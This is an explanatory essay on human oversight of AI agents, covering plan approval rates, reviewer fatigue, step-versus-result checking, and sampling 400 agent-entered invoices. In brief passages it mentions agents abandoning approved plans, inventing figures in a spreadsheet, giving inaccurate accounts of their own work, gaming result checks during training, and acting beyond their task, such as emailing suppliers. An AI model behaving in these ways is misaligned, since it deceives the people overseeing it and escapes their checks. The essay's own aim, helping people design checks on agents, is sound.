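Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. A rejection may be a request for another version, so the 39% does not show how many plans contained errors. The difference does suggest that many users form an opinion about a plan but approve single actions almost automatically.

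In an experiment for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked through a programming session in which one request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. They refused it in 13.6% of cases. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default. The testers might also have been more careful with projects of their own. The decline within a session is still a good reason to ask people fewer questions.

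Experienced users of Claude Code seem to have moved from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

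There is less evidence about how people read plans. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, 12 people thought aloud while looking at a plan and the draft based on it. Only four went through the plan first and used it to judge the draft. Three consulted it as needed.

Reviewing a plan carefully can't prevent an agent from abandoning it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' complaints about work they had delegated. In 11.5% of the complaints, the agent departed from the expected course, which included plans the user had approved. In 1.8%, the agent made a bad plan, which is the only one of these two problems that approval addresses. People who post complaints are not a random sample, and users who approve plans may have already removed the worst ones.

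Some results favour plan review more clearly. *SPOQ* (2026), which presents a system for teams of programming agents, reports that human review during planning improved the plans and left almost no defects in the finished software, though the system's developers tested this on their own set of tasks. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) says it is still unknown whether written plans improve ordinary software projects, and suggests comparing how often projects later undo changes made with and without a plan.

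### Checking the steps or the result

The case for checking steps is strongest when nobody can judge the result in time. Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 yet, but a reader can check its sources and assumptions today. Checking steps can also uncover problems that are hard to see in the result, such as the invented figures in the office study's spreadsheet. Checking only results is even riskier when developers use those checks to train a model, because training rewards anything that passes, including ways to pass without doing the work.

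People's ideas of the right steps, however, come from how people work. An agent can enter invoices with a script that an office worker would not choose to use and may not be able to read. If the worker insists on familiar steps, the agent has to click through the form, which in the earlier example takes 67 minutes instead of 3. Following the expected steps is also weak evidence of success. In the bug-fixing experiment, agents that failed had followed the plan about as closely as agents that succeeded. A person with little time to supervise may therefore do better to spend it describing a good result precisely.

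Whether to check an agent's steps or its result depends on what the person can test. Checking the steps requires someone who understands them and a record of what the agent did, since a model's own account may be wrong. Checking the result requires a test that bad work would fail. For invoices, the worker can compare the database with the originals. A forecast allows no such test, so a person who can't follow its reasoning has no good way to check it.

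### Where a check is worth its cost

A check takes time, so it should save more than it costs. If it finds every error, and if correcting an error at once takes almost no time, it pays when

**chance of an error × cost of fixing it later > cost of the check**

Suppose a step has a 5% chance of an error that would take 120 minutes to repair at the end. The expected loss is 6 minutes, so a check that catches every error is worth at most 6 minutes. A check by a reviewer who notices half of the errors is worth at most 3 minutes, and a check by one who notices 5%, like the testers late in a session, is worth at most 18 seconds.

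The start of a task is one of two points where checking the plan most affects later work, because a misunderstanding there affects everything that follows. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), one developer explains that when a request is vague, it is important to review the plan before the agent does a lot of work and uses a lot of tokens.

The other is just before an action that is hard to undo. In the invoice example, a faulty script loses 300 minutes if it has already sent the wrong payments, but only 3 if it has just filled in a draft. With a one-in-four chance of a fault, a check between the draft and the payments therefore saves about 74 minutes on average, while a check after the payments saves nothing. Similarly, several people in the Magentic-UI study wanted to approve payments, while half of the participants saw no need to approve adding an item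 to a shopping basket.

### Checking 400 invoices without reading the script

The office worker can check the draft without understanding the program that produced it. Comparing a record with the original invoice might take 30 seconds, so checking all 400 would take 200 minutes, as long as entering them by hand. Checking 20 takes 10 minutes. If a share *e* of the records is wrong and the worker picks *n* at random,

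**chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ**

If 5% of the records are wrong, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing no errors, so checking the sample reveals the problem 64% of the time.

| Share of records that are wrong | Chance of finding one among 20 | Chance of finding one among 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The true chances are slightly higher, because the worker never picks the same record twice. Even so, finding no errors in a sample of 20 is only weak evidence that the records are correct. If 14% of the records (56 invoices) were wrong, a sample of 20 would still contain no errors about one time in 20.

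Random samples catch some faults much more reliably than others. If a script misreads every date, the error will show in the first record checked. A sample may miss a fault that affects only foreign-currency invoices, so the worker should also check one invoice of each unusual kind. A single invoice with an extra zero has only a 5% chance of being among the 20, however much money it involves. A sample drawn from the database cannot reveal an invoice that the script skipped.

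Two quick comparisons cover some of these gaps. If the number of records doesn't match the number of invoices, the script has skipped or repeated some. If an independent total of the amounts doesn't match the total in the database, at least one amount is wrong. Neither comparison would reveal that the script had swapped two suppliers' payments, and none of these checks would show that it had also emailed every supplier. To prevent or detect that, the worker needs limits on what the script can do, or a record of everything it did.

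The agent enters 400 records in one step, while the worker checks single records, a count and a total. Because the work doesn't have to be checked in the same units in which it was done, an agent can work in the way that suits it, as long as it produces something a person can check. More of the effort then comes before the script runs, when the worker has to say what a correct result looks like, ask for a draft with the invoice number beside each record and a list of any invoices the agent couldn't read, and keep the payments locked until the check is done.
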